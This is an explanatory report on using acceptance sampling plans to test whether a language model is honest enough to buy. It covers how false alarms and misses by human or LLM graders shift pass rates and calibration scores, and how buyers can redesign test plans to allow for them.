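# Grading Errors by Human Raters and LLM Graders in Acceptance Tests of AI Honesty

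## What is an acceptance test for AI honesty, and what is a grading error?

A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take a product. Industry has long used such tests on goods too numerous or too costly to check one by one. A buyer can test a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary prose, in the same way. The buyer asks the model a few hundred questions, a grader labels each answer honest or dishonest, and the buyer accepts the model if few enough answers are labeled dishonest. The grader may be a person or another language model. Both sometimes mislabel answers, and those mistakes change which models pass.

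### Sampling plans and their two risks

In acceptance sampling, a buyer must accept or refuse a whole lot, which is a batch of similar items, such as 10,000 fuses. Each fuse is a unit, and a fuse that fails its specification is a defective unit, or defect for short. The method grew out of munitions testing, where, according to CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling*, some tests destroyed the item, so it was impossible to test every one. The US military published tables of ready-made sampling plans, and Montgomery's textbook chapter *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes* pairs the best-known set, Military Standard 105E, with its civilian counterparts, ANSI/ASQC Z1.4 and ISO 2859.

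The simplest plan consists of two numbers, written (n, c). The inspector draws n units at random and counts the defective ones. If the count is c or lower, the buyer accepts the whole lot; otherwise the buyer rejects it.

Take n = 300 and c = 6, and let the units be a model's answers. Suppose the buyer regards a model that answers dishonestly 1% of the time as good enough to accept, and one that does so 4% of the time as bad enough to reject. This is the running example from here on. Write p for the true rate, the share of the model's answers that really are dishonest. With a perfect grader and independent answers, the chance of passing is the chance of drawing six or fewer dishonest answers out of 300. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, give the standard binomial formula:

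$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d}\, p^{d} (1-p)^{n-d}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly d dishonest answers, and the sum runs over every count that the plan tolerates. For the running example it gives these values:

| True dishonesty rate p | Dishonest answers expected in 300 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 96.7% |
| 2% | 6 | 60.6% |
| 3% | 9 | 20.3% |
| 4% | 12 | 4.3% |

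A plot of the last column against the first is the plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve. It starts near certainty for very honest models and falls towards zero as p rises. The two agreed rates pick out two points on it, and each point carries a risk. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a model good enough to accept, here 3.3% for a model at exactly 1%. The consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a model bad enough to reject, here 4.3% for a model at exactly 4%. (Older standards have other names for them: the Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) lists a supplier's and a purchaser's risk.)

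With n fixed, changing c lowers one party's risk but raises the other's. At c = 5, the consumer's risk falls to 1.9%, but the producer's risk rises to 8.3%. At c = 7, the consumer's risk is 8.5% and the producer's is 1.1%. Lowering both risks at once requires more answers. A smaller test with the same 2% limit on failures in the sample raises both. With n = 100 and c = 2, the 4% model passes 23% of the time and the 1% model fails 8% of the time.

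The buyer should name two rates. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US defence testers, describes them as the level of performance that should pass and the level that should fail. He complains that defence programmes often name only one required level. The buyer's and vendor's risks then add up to 1, so protecting the buyer means failing most vendors who just meet the requirement. In his example, the requirement is at most 10% failures, and the test allows 2 failures in 50 trials. A vendor whose system has a 5% failure rate, half the allowed rate, passes only 54% of the time. A contract that said only "no more than 4% dishonest answers" would have the same problem. Under the running plan, a model with a 2% rate fails about two times in five.

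### From a lot of fuses to a model

In an acceptance test for AI honesty, the lot is the model's behaviour on a defined set of prompts, the unit is one graded answer, and a defect is a dishonest answer. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the assumptions behind it apply less well.

Truett limits the method to a task repeated under the same conditions, because every trial has to come from the same population. Unlike a lot of fuses, a population of prompts doesn't exist until someone writes down which prompts belong to it, so p depends on both the model and that list. Suppose a model answers dishonestly on 1% of plain factual questions and on 7% of questions that put it under pressure to mislead. On an even mix of the two, its rate is 4%, which the buyer in the running example wants to reject. If pressure questions make up a tenth of the list, the same model's rate is 1.6%. A pass therefore applies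 to the listed prompts, and it applies to real use only to the extent that the list resembles real use.

Repeated runs cause a different difficulty, because most language models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can draw an honest answer once and a dishonest one the next time. If the buyer draws 300 prompts at random from a long list and asks each once, the binomial formula still works, with p as the average over the list. By the rule of thumb that Maisano and colleagues cite, "long" means at least ten times the sample, here 3,000 prompts. For a shorter list with a single stored answer per prompt, the buyer needs the hypergeometric formula, which accounts for drawing without replacement. The binomial formula can be wrong when the buyer asks a few prompts many times. Suppose the buyer asks 30 prompts ten times each, and the model is always dishonest on 4% of the list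 and never on the rest. One bad prompt in the sample yields ten dishonest answers and fails the model, so the model passes only if the sample contains no bad prompts. Its chance of passing is 29%, compared with 4.3% when the buyer asks 300 separate prompts. A model with 1% of bad prompts passes 74% of the time instead of 97%. Real models presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so the buyer cannot always treat 300 answers as 300 separate units.

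A vendor who hosts a model can also alter it the week after the test, whereas delivered fuses stay as they were when the inspector sampled them. If the vendor does this, the buyer is then using a different model from the one they accepted.

The last problem with the fuse analogy is that an inspector can measure a fuse against a specification, but a false answer is not always dishonest. The model may lack the fact, or it may give the right answer when asked plainly, and only the second case looks like dishonesty. Telling the two apart takes evidence beyond the answer itself, and methods for getting that evidence differ. Before the test begins, the buyer therefore needs a written definition of a dishonest answer and someone to apply it 300 times.

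### What government buyers ask for

US government purchasing is a natural place to look for numerical honesty criteria, because the military played a part in the history of sampling and the present administration has ordered agencies to buy truthful models. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, requires that LLMs bought by federal agencies follow a principle it calls "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, turns this principle into purchasing instructions. Every new LLM contract must now include terms on compliance. At a minimum, agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use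 policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of training, known risks and test scores), user guides, and a channel for reporting bad outputs. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for benchmark scores on honesty or accuracy. The memorandum sets no minimum score, sample size or limit on grading errors. It covers the military departments but exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too.

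The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, has gone a step closer to an acceptance test. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the GSA's LLM clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though formal rulemaking is still to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main duty, which is that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy. The government reserves the right to run automated assessments of truthfulness and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that makes the outputs less truthful, which partly addresses the problem of a delivered lot that later changes.

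An automated assessment needs an automated grader, and the passages that Will quotes include no pass mark or error limit for that grader. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) write in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that, under the June draft, the government need not disclose its benchmarks, test data or methods to contractors. A vendor who failed under those terms would struggle to find out whether the model or the grader was at fault.

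Defence buyers have deadlines for setting AI standards but so far no numerical standard to apply. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its chief digital and AI officer to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion within 90 days". R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the order and a critic who thought the timeline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, had already ordered a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and test procedures, by 1 June 2027. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracting policy office issued guidance in October 2026 on truth-seeking in AI purchases.

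A search of the federal and defence rules of 2025 and 2026 found no maximum dishonesty rate for a language model and no limit on grader error. The budget office's memorandum and section 1533 contain neither. Such numbers are most likely to appear in the Pentagon's objectivity benchmarks, its October guidance or the framework due in 2027. Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to standardize AI safety thresholds for procurement. For now, a buyer who wants a plan like (300, 6) has to write it into the contract.

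### False alarms and misses

A buyer who uses a sampling plan from the standard tables also accepts the assumption that inspection is free of error. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) describes this assumption as embedded in the design of sampling plans. Maisano and colleagues find it in the military standards and in ISO 2859, which are traditionally based on a single inspector who never errs. In Montgomery's chapter, inspection error is covered only in an online supplement. The assumption may do little harm when a gauge checks the width of a bolt, but it needs checking when a person or a language model judges honesty.

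A grader can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an honest answer labeled dishonest, and a miss is a dishonest answer labeled honest. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of honest answers that are false alarms, and the miss rate, b, is the share of dishonest answers that are misses. Both errors are judged against a reference label, a verdict treated as the truth, which usually comes from experts or from the way the test item was built.

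The miss rate and the false-alarm rate have different denominators, which are easy to mix up. Suppose a grader labels 1,000 answers, of which 20 are dishonest. It catches 15 of the 20 and also flags 10 of the 980 honest ones. Its miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 10 in 980, or about 1%. The proportion of flagged answers that were honest, 10 in 25, is a different quantity, and it would change if dishonest answers were more common. Together, p, a and b determine the apparent rate p*, the share of answers the grader can be expected to call dishonest. In this sample, that share is 2.5%, while the true rate is 2%.

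Readers who go to the literature should check each paper's vocabulary before copying a number out of it. "False positive" and "sensitivity" depend on what the paper counts as a positive. In work on lie detection the positive is naturally a lie. In work that scores truthfulness it may be a truthful answer, and then every term changes sides:

| Term in the paper | If "positive" means dishonest | If "positive" means honest |
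|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | a | b |
| False negative rate | b | a |
| Sensitivity | 1 − b | 1 − a |
| Specificity | 1 − a | 1 − b |

"Type I error" is worse, because writers apply it both to single items and to whole lots. Khan and Duffuaa use it for a good item classified as defective, a false alarm. Truett uses it for the verdict on the whole system, and shows that its meaning there depends on what the tester presumes. In lot sampling, the tester presumes the product is good, so a Type I error is rejecting a good system, and its probability is the producer's risk. In traditional defence testing, the tester presumes the system falls short until the data show otherwise, so a Type I error is accepting a bad system, and its probability is the consumer's risk. Quality-control writers also use α and β for these two risks, which are easily confused with a and b. From here on, "false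 alarm" and "miss" refer to single answers, and "producer's risk" and "consumer's risk" refer to the verdict on the model.

False alarms have many more chances to occur than misses. A sample of 300 answers from the 1% model contains, on average, 297 honest answers that the grader could wrongly flag and 3 dishonest ones that it could miss. For the 4% model, the averages are 288 and 12.

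## How do grading errors change a model's chance of passing?

The flags in an acceptance test are a mixture of right and wrong ones. The wrong ones are false alarms, a share a(1 − p) of all answers, and the right ones are the dishonest answers that the grader catches, a share (1 − b)p. Together they give the apparent rate:

$$p^{*} = a(1-p) + (1-b)\,p$$

Suppose the grader in the running example has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%. It labels about 98% of the 1% model's answers correctly. But in 300 answers from that model, it flags an average of 5.94 of the 297 honest answers and 2.4 of the 3 dishonest ones. The average total is 8.34 flags, or 2.78% of the sample, and the plan allows only 6.

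We assume for now that the grader's mistakes on different answers are independent. Each randomly drawn answer then has the same probability p* of being flagged, rightly or wrongly, so the number of flags follows the same binomial formula as before, with p* in place of p. An imperfectly graded model's chance of passing can therefore be read from the perfect-grader curve at the model's apparent rate, p*. The table lists these chances for the plan (300, 6) and several graders.

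| True rate p | Perfect grader | a = 2%, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 20% | a = 0, b = 40% | a = 2%, b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60.6% | 100% | 100% | 60.6% |
| 1% | 96.7% | 20.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 27.0% |
| 2% | 60.6% | 4.6% | 79.2% | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| 3% | 20.3% | 0.7% | 41.8% | 70.3% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 41.8% | 0.5% |

When the grader makes both kinds of error, the 1% model passes 27% of the time instead of 97%. The producer's risk rises from 3% to 73%, although the model and the plan are unchanged. If the grader never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of dishonest answers, the 4% model passes 42% of the time instead of 4%. The top row is perhaps the most awkward for a buyer, because a model that never gives a dishonest answer still fails about two times in five if the grader's false-alarm rate is 2%.

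### Where the formula comes from

Chakravartty (2023), in *Studies on Some Error Prone Attribute Sampling Inspection Plans*, traces the study of imperfect inspection to the quality engineer Joseph Juran, who wrote about inspectors' errors in 1935. Chakravartty credits the formula for the observed defective rate to Freeman and colleagues at Columbia University. In 1973 Collins, Case and Bennett worked out how the two errors change a single sampling plan's chance of accepting a lot, and gave a method for designing plans that account for them. According to Chakravartty, Collins and colleagues found that error rates of 25% or more were not uncommon even among the most experienced inspectors.

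A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), then derived the distribution of the number of flagged items, given the number of truly defective items in the sample. The basic theory was more or less settled by the end of the decade. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978) reported that simple methods already existed for finding the OC curve under inspector error and for redesigning a plan to restore a chosen curve. It challenged the assumption that an inspector's error rates stay constant, which is discussed further below.

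Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) have since used the same expression in *Noisy but Valid*, which is about certifying that a language model's failure rate is below a threshold when another model does the grading. They convert the threshold into the failure rate the grader would report, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × threshold, where a positive is an incorrect answer. FPR is therefore a and TPR is 1 − b, which gives the formula above. For a threshold of 4% and the example grader, the converted threshold is 5.12%.

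### Why false alarms matter more than misses

Raising the false-alarm rate a by one percentage point adds 1 − p points to the apparent rate, while raising the miss rate b by one point subtracts p points. The ratio between these effects is 99 to 1 for the 1% model and 24 to 1 for the 4% model. A grader with a 2% false-alarm rate would need to miss 48% of the 4% model's dishonest answers to bring the apparent rate back to 4%. For the 1% model, no miss rate is high enough, because false alarms alone would produce an apparent rate of 1.98%.

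Even a small false-alarm rate can greatly reduce a model's chance of passing. At a = 1% and b = 0, the 1% model's chance of passing under the plan (300, 6) falls from 97% to 61%.

Chakravartty tabulates apparent defective rates for several pairs of error rates, at true defective rates from 0.5% to 20%. At a true rate of 0.5%, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% doubles the apparent rate to 1.0%, whereas a miss rate of 25% lowers it only to 0.38%. At a true rate of 20%, the same false-alarm rate raises the apparent rate only to 20.4%, while the same miss rate lowers it to 15%. False alarms therefore dominate only when defects are rare, and they would not dominate in a test where a large share of the answers were dishonest. Chakravartty also cites Gao and Tang, who found that when defects are rare, misses have a marginal effect on acceptance compared with false alarms in chain sampling, a scheme that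 uses the results of earlier lots.

Grading errors also change the chance of passing in double sampling, where the inspector draws a second sample if the first is inconclusive. Rodriguez's tables for *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling* include a plan that inspects 20 items from a lot of 100, accepts the lot at 0 or 1 flags, rejects it at 6 or more, and otherwise inspects 40 more items and accepts if the total is at most 5. With perfect inspection, this plan always accepts a lot with 5 defective items, since the total can't exceed 5. It still does if the inspector misses a quarter of the defects, but flagging a tenth of the good items cuts the chance of acceptance to 22%. A lot with 10 defective items has a 53% chance of acceptance with perfect inspection. The misses alone raise it to 82%, the false alarms alone lower it to 8%, and both together lower it to 15%. A 10% false-alarm rate is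 high, but the errors move the chance of acceptance in the same direction as in the running example. *Effects of False and Incomplete Identification of Defective Items* also covers two-stage plans and describes how to allow for the cost of a better inspection technique when the first grading is inconclusive.

False alarms have a benefit for factories that partly offsets their harm, but the buyer of a model doesn't get it. When a factory rejects a lot, it often inspects every item and replaces the bad ones. Khan and Duffuaa plot the effects for a plan with n = 150 and c = 5, using a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 15% from Collins, Case and Bennett. False alarms increase the amount of inspection, but they also reduce the share of defective goods that the factory finally ships, because more lots are fully inspected. Nobody can sort a rejected language model this way, keeping its honest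 answers and replacing the rest. When a model is falsely rejected, the vendor loses a sale and the buyer is left with a worse model or none.

### What misses do to the curve

Misses look harmless in the 1% row of the table, where they even help the vendor. Their effect is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

$$p^{*} = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

The false-alarm rate a is the lowest rate a grader reports, which is the rate for a perfectly honest model. Grading multiplies any real difference between two models by the slope, 1 − a − b. The two models in the running example are 3 percentage points apart. A grader with a = 0 and b = 40% reports 0.6% for one and 2.4% for the other, a gap of 1.8 points. With a = 2% and b = 20%, the gap is 2.34 points. Miss rates are usually higher than false-alarm rates, so they usually reduce the gap more.

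If a + b equals 1, the slope is zero and every model has the same chance of passing. For example, a grader that flags 30% of both honest and dishonest answers has a miss rate of 70%, so its two error rates add up to 1. Feng and colleagues exclude this case because the grader's labels carry no information. If a + b is more than 1, worse models pass more often. Maisano and colleagues show the extreme case, in which every inspector gets every item wrong and the OC curve turns upside down.

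Grading errors raise both the risk of passing a bad model and the risk of failing a good one only when the rate at which false alarms and misses cancel out lies between the two agreed rates. In the running example, with a = 2% and b = 20%, they raise only the risk of failing a good model. The 4% model passes 0.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% under a perfect grader, because false alarms raise the apparent rate by more than misses lower it. Writers on sampling often say that inspection errors flatten the OC curve, and Maisano and colleagues take this to mean that the plan accepts more bad lots and rejects more good ones, but the example shows that both don't always happen.

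### When the errors seem to cancel

That balance point is easy to find. False alarms and misses are equally numerous when a(1 − p) = bp, so the apparent rate equals the true rate at

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

For a = 2% and b = 20%, this rate is 9.1%. The grader overstates dishonesty for any model below that rate and understates it for any model above it.

A grader with a = 1% and b = 49% has errors that balance at 2%. In 1,000 answers from a 2% model, it averages 9.8 false alarms and 9.8 missed dishonest answers, so it reports 2% on average. A buyer who tried the grader on only this model and compared its total with the true total would find nothing wrong. Under the plan (300, 6), the 2% model passes 60.6% of the time, just as it would with a perfect grader.

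The errors cancel in the total at one value of p, but not for the 1% and 4% models, whose apparent rates are 1.5% and 3%. The slope is still 0.5, so the difference between the good model and the bad one is halved. The 1% model passes 83% of the time instead of 97%, and the 4% model passes 20% of the time instead of 4%, so the producer's risk and the consumer's risk have each grown about fivefold. Agreement between a grader's total and the true total is weak evidence that the grader is fit for an acceptance test, because the totals can match even when the grader flags the wrong answers.

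### Zero-failure plans

Some buyers will want a stricter plan with c = 0, under which a single dishonest answer fails the model. This rule is easy to explain, and no one has to defend a contract that tolerates six dishonest answers. It also needs only a small sample. A model with a 4% rate of dishonest answers has a 4.7% chance (0.96^75) of giving none in 75 answers, so the plan (75, 0) rejects it about 95% of the time.

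Even with a perfect grader, the plan is hard on vendors, since a model that answers dishonestly 1% of the time passes only 47% of the time. Grading errors make the plan close to unusable. The chance of passing is (1 − p*)ⁿ, and p* equals a for a perfectly honest model. Such a model passes 47% of the time when a = 1% and only 22% of the time when a = 2%. *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors* (Chattinnawat, 2013) reports that acceptance also drops sharply in industrial plans, even when both error rates are only 1%.

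If the grader makes false alarms but no misses, the formula factors into (1 − a)ⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ. The false alarms multiply every model's chance of passing by the same number, (1 − a)ⁿ, which is 0.22 for n = 75 and a = 2%. They make the test harder to pass without making it any better at telling models apart.

Misses are much less of a problem here. With b = 20% and a = 0, the 4% model passes the plan (75, 0) 8.7% of the time, and increasing the sample to 93 answers brings that back below 5%. However, a bigger sample makes an honest model more likely to fail because of false alarms. A buyer might require zero failures in 300 answers, which rejects a 1% model 95% of the time. At a = 2%, a perfectly honest model would pass that test about once in 430 attempts.

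For an honest model to pass the plan (75, 0) at least 95% of the time, the grader's false-alarm rate must be no more than 0.068%, or about one honest answer in 1,460. A buyer who can't show that the grader is this accurate should either allow some failures or have someone recheck each flag before it counts. Rechecking involves more than one grader, which this report discusses later.

### Redesigning the plan

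A buyer who knows a and b can adjust the plan to account for them. The simplest change is to keep the sample at 300 and raise the limit c to allow for the expected false alarms. For the grader with a = 2% and b = 20%, the risks are as follows.

| Limit c, with n = 300 | 1% model fails | 4% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.0% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 32.5% | 5.4% |
| 11 | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| 13 | 4.3% | 32.4% |

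At c = 13, a good model is about as likely to pass as before, but the buyer now accepts the 4% model a third of the time. No limit keeps both the vendor's and the buyer's risks near the original 3% and 4%. Moving the limit corrects for the shift in the apparent rate, but not for the lost slope or the extra random variation that false alarms add to the count. The buyer needs more answers to compensate for those two effects.

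To find how many, convert the two agreed rates into apparent rates and design an ordinary plan for those. The 1% and 4% in the contract become 2.78% and 5.12%. Write p₁ and p₂ for the agreed rates, p₁* and p₂* for their apparent versions, and z for the normal quantile that goes with the chosen risk, 1.645 for a risk of 5%. The normal approximation for the sample size, with both risks equal, is

$$n \approx \frac{z^{2}\left(\sqrt{p_1^{*}(1-p_1^{*})} + \sqrt{p_2^{*}(1-p_2^{*})}\right)^{2}}{(1-a-b)^{2}\,(p_2-p_1)^{2}}$$

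With a perfect grader this gives about 260 answers, and with the example grader about 730. The increase has two roughly equal causes. The smaller slope in the denominator multiplies the sample by 1.64, and the larger variance in the numerator multiplies it by 1.70. An exact search of the binomial formula gives slightly different figures, because n and c have to be whole numbers:

| Grader | Smallest n with both risks at most 5% | Limit c |
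|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 261 | 5 |
| a = 0, b = 20% | 326 | 5 |
| a = 0, b = 40% | 436 | 5 |
| a = 2%, b = 0 | 526 | 22 |
| a = 2%, b = 20% | 745 | 28 |
| a = 1%, b = 49% | 1,043 | 22 |

If a grader's only errors are misses, the buyer keeps the same limit and divides the sample size by about 1 − b. False alarms increase the required sample more, and a false-alarm rate of 2% by itself doubles it. The grader in the last row, whose errors cancelled out at 2%, needs the largest sample, with four times as many answers as a perfect grader needs.

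Feng and colleagues' method gives the same limit. It subtracts a margin for sampling error from the translated threshold of 5.12%. For a buyer who knows a and b exactly and wants a consumer's risk of 5%, the critical value for 745 answers is 3.79%, and a model stays below it with 28 flags or fewer.

Khan and Duffuaa advise buyers to estimate the inspectors' average error in well-designed experiments, train the inspectors if it is too high, and then use plans that include the error. That order matters in a test of honesty because reducing grading errors first can shrink the required sample. In the example, eliminating the 2% false-alarm rate would cut it from 745 answers to 326. This probably saves little money on generating answers, since a language model can produce 745 cheaply. But when people do the grading, each extra answer takes expert time, and the money may be better spent on a clearer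 definition of dishonesty than on another 400 labels.

The redesigned plan also depends on accurate values of a and b. Suppose the buyer adopts (745, 28) for a grader whose false-alarm rate is really 1% rather than 2%. The plan then allows for too many false alarms, and the 4% model passes 33% of the time. If the rate is really 3%, the 1% model passes only 54% of the time. The plan was meant to hold both risks to 5%, but an error of one percentage point in a, in either direction, raises one of them far above that. Estimating a to within a point takes a good deal of labeled data.

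### What the formula assumes

The binomial formula assumes that the grader's mistakes on different answers are independent. They wouldn't be if something affected a whole test run at once. For example, an ambiguous line in the grading instructions might lead an LLM grader to flag 4% of honest answers on half of all runs and none on the other half. Its average false-alarm rate would still be 2%. With that rate and a 20% miss rate, the formula predicts that the 1% model passes 27% of the time and the 4% model 0.5%, but the actual figures would be 50% and 7.7%. The 1% model would pass 99% of the time on runs without false alarms and 1% of the time on the others, so its result would depend almost entirely on which kind of run the buyer happened to get. Taking a larger sample within the same run wouldn't help.

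The formula also works when some answers are harder to judge than others. If the buyer draws answers at random from a long list and the errors are independent, only the average error rates enter the formula. Kotz and Johnson (1981), in *Incomplete and False Identification Distributions*, point out that their results generalize to lots made up of several groups, each with its own probability of being called defective. For example, suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of honest answers to plain questions and 8% of honest answers to ambiguous ones. If a fifth of the questions on the list are ambiguous, the grader's false-alarm rate is 2%, and the binomial formula with a = 2% is correct for that list.

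If the mix changes so that two fifths of the questions are ambiguous, the same grader has a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and the 1% model's chance of passing the plan (300, 6) falls below 3%. So a and b depend on the questions as well as the grader, and a buyer who copies them from someone else's test may be using the wrong numbers even if the grader is the same.

Error rates may also change with the defect rate. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* cites many studies in which inspectors' errors changed systematically with factors such as the quality of the incoming goods, the complexity of the item and the type of fault. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) accounts for this in the design of the plan. It gives each inspector a score from 0 to 1 for "lability", the ability to respond to the costs, rewards and probabilities in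 the task. An inspector with a score of 0 has constant error rates, while one with a score of 1 has error rates that shift in opposite directions as the defective share changes. The apparent-rate formula still works for such a grader at any single value of p, but a and b must be the values for that p, so a buyer can't draw the whole OC curve from one pair of values. A later section covers a more serious version of the problem, in which errors depend on which model is being tested.

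### Short prompt lists

For a short list with one stored answer per prompt, where the binomial formula is only an approximation, the exact calculation has two steps. First use the hypergeometric formula to find the probability P(d) that the sample contains d dishonest answers. Then, for each d, add the number of those that the grader catches to the number of false alarms among the other n − d:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{d} P(d)\; P\big(\text{Bin}(d,\,1-b) + \text{Bin}(n-d,\,a) \le c\big)$$

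Here Bin(m, q) is the number of successes in m independent trials, each with success probability q. Kotz and Johnson give this distribution and show that it approaches the simple binomial with rate p* as the list gets longer.

With a perfect grader, the exact and binomial formulas can give very different results. If the list has only 600 prompts and the buyer tests half of them under the plan (300, 6), the 1% model always passes because the whole list contains only 6 dishonest answers. The binomial formula gives it a 96.7% chance. The 4% model has 24 dishonest answers and passes 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.3% by the binomial formula. With grading errors of a = 2% and b = 20%, much of this difference disappears, and the 1% model passes about 26% of the time by the exact formula and 27% by the binomial one. Testing half of the list still removes much of the uncertainty about how many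 dishonest answers it contains, but most of the 1% model's flags are now false alarms, and the number of false alarms varies just as much on a short list as on a long one.

Kotz and Johnson similarly found that the results are quite sensitive to the false-alarm rate but not to the fraction of the lot that the inspector samples. However, their tables cover only samples of 10 from lots of 100 and 200, so that fraction is never more than a tenth. The 600-prompt example shows that a larger fraction can matter when the grader is good.

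For zero-failure plans, Chattinnawat found that the binomial approximation overstates the chance of acceptance, especially when defects are rare, and that the gap narrows as the miss rate rises. Under the plan (75, 0) with a list of 500 prompts, the 4% model passes 3.6% of the time with a perfect grader, while the binomial formula gives 4.7%. With a false-alarm rate of a = 2% and a miss rate of b = 20%, the figures are 1.7% and 1.9%. Using the binomial formula will rarely cause a serious error for a buyer with a short list, since false alarms matter much more than the approximation error.

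The exact answer may be easier to get by simulation than by algebra. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024), which applies acceptance sampling to labeled datasets, describes the hypergeometric version as intricate and difficult to implement, and checks its code by simulating each plan 1,000 times. A buyer can mark 4% of a 600-prompt list as dishonest, then repeatedly draw 300 prompts, flip labels at the rates a and b, and count how often the number labeled dishonest stays within the limit.

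## How do grading errors distort a test of calibration?

The plans described so far count dishonest answers. A buyer may also want to test a model's calibration, which is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time misleads its users even if no single answer is a lie. To measure calibration, the buyer collects answers with a stated confidence, has a grader mark each one right or wrong, groups the answers by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

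In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested calibration on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, then sorted the answers into 15 confidence bands. The models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses ten equal bands and this formula:

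$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\big|$$

Here n_k is the number of answers in band k, N is the total, and acc_k and conf_k are the band's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 7.5 points.

A low ECE can be misleading even with a perfect grader. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives an example in which overconfident and underconfident predictions fall in the same band and cancel, leaving an ECE of 0.3 points despite extreme miscalibration.

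### The distorted curve

Let q be a group's true accuracy. Write f for the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and m for the share of wrong answers that it marks right. (The letters differ from a and b because a wrong answer is not always dishonest.) The group's observed accuracy is then, on average,

$$q^{*} = (1-f)\,q + m\,(1-q)$$

This is the apparent-rate formula again, counting right answers instead of dishonest ones. For a grader with f = 3% and m = 20%, a perfectly calibrated model gets these results:

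| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Observed accuracy | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.5% | underconfident by 8.5 points |
| 60% | 66.2% | underconfident by 6.2 points |
| 70% | 73.9% | underconfident by 3.9 points |
| 80% | 81.6% | underconfident by 1.6 points |
| 90% | 89.3% | overconfident by 0.7 points |
| 95% | 93.2% | overconfident by 1.8 points |

As with false alarms and misses, the two kinds of error balance at one point, q = m/(m + f), which is 87% here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same crossover for a model's overall accuracy in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Hanada and Futami (2026) apply the formula at each level of confidence in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. They add that grading more answers does not remove the bias, and a majority vote among graders does not always remove it.

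Grading errors can also make a model look less overconfident than it is. If a model's stated confidence is 95% and its true accuracy is 60%, this grader measures its accuracy as 66.2%, which shrinks the gap from 35 percentage points to about 29.

### A contractual limit on calibration error

Suppose the contract limits ECE to 3 points, and a perfectly calibrated model spreads its answers evenly over the five confidence levels from 50% to 90%. With the grader above, the gaps between its stated confidence and its measured accuracy average 4.2 points, so it fails however many answers the buyer grades. A second model has the same true accuracies but states 58.5%, 66.2%, 73.9%, 81.6% and 89.3%. Its measured ECE approaches zero as the sample grows, so the buyer would accept it even though its true ECE is 4.2 points.

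Small samples raise the score further. Each band's accuracy differs from its true value by chance, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, the chance differences cannot cancel across bands. The perfectly calibrated model has roughly these average scores:

| Answers graded | ECE with a perfect grader | ECE with f = 3%, m = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 3,000 | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
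| 30,000 | 0.4 points | 4.2 points |

With 300 answers, then, a 3-point limit is unrealistic even with perfect grading. A larger sample solves that problem, but it doesn't remove the gap caused by grading errors. Before writing a limit into a contract, the buyer can simulate how a perfectly calibrated model would score with the planned sample and the grader's estimated error rates. The result depends on the confidence levels the model uses. If a calibrated model always states 90% confidence, grading errors create a gap of only 0.7 points, so that model can meet the same limit much more easily than one that varies its confidence.

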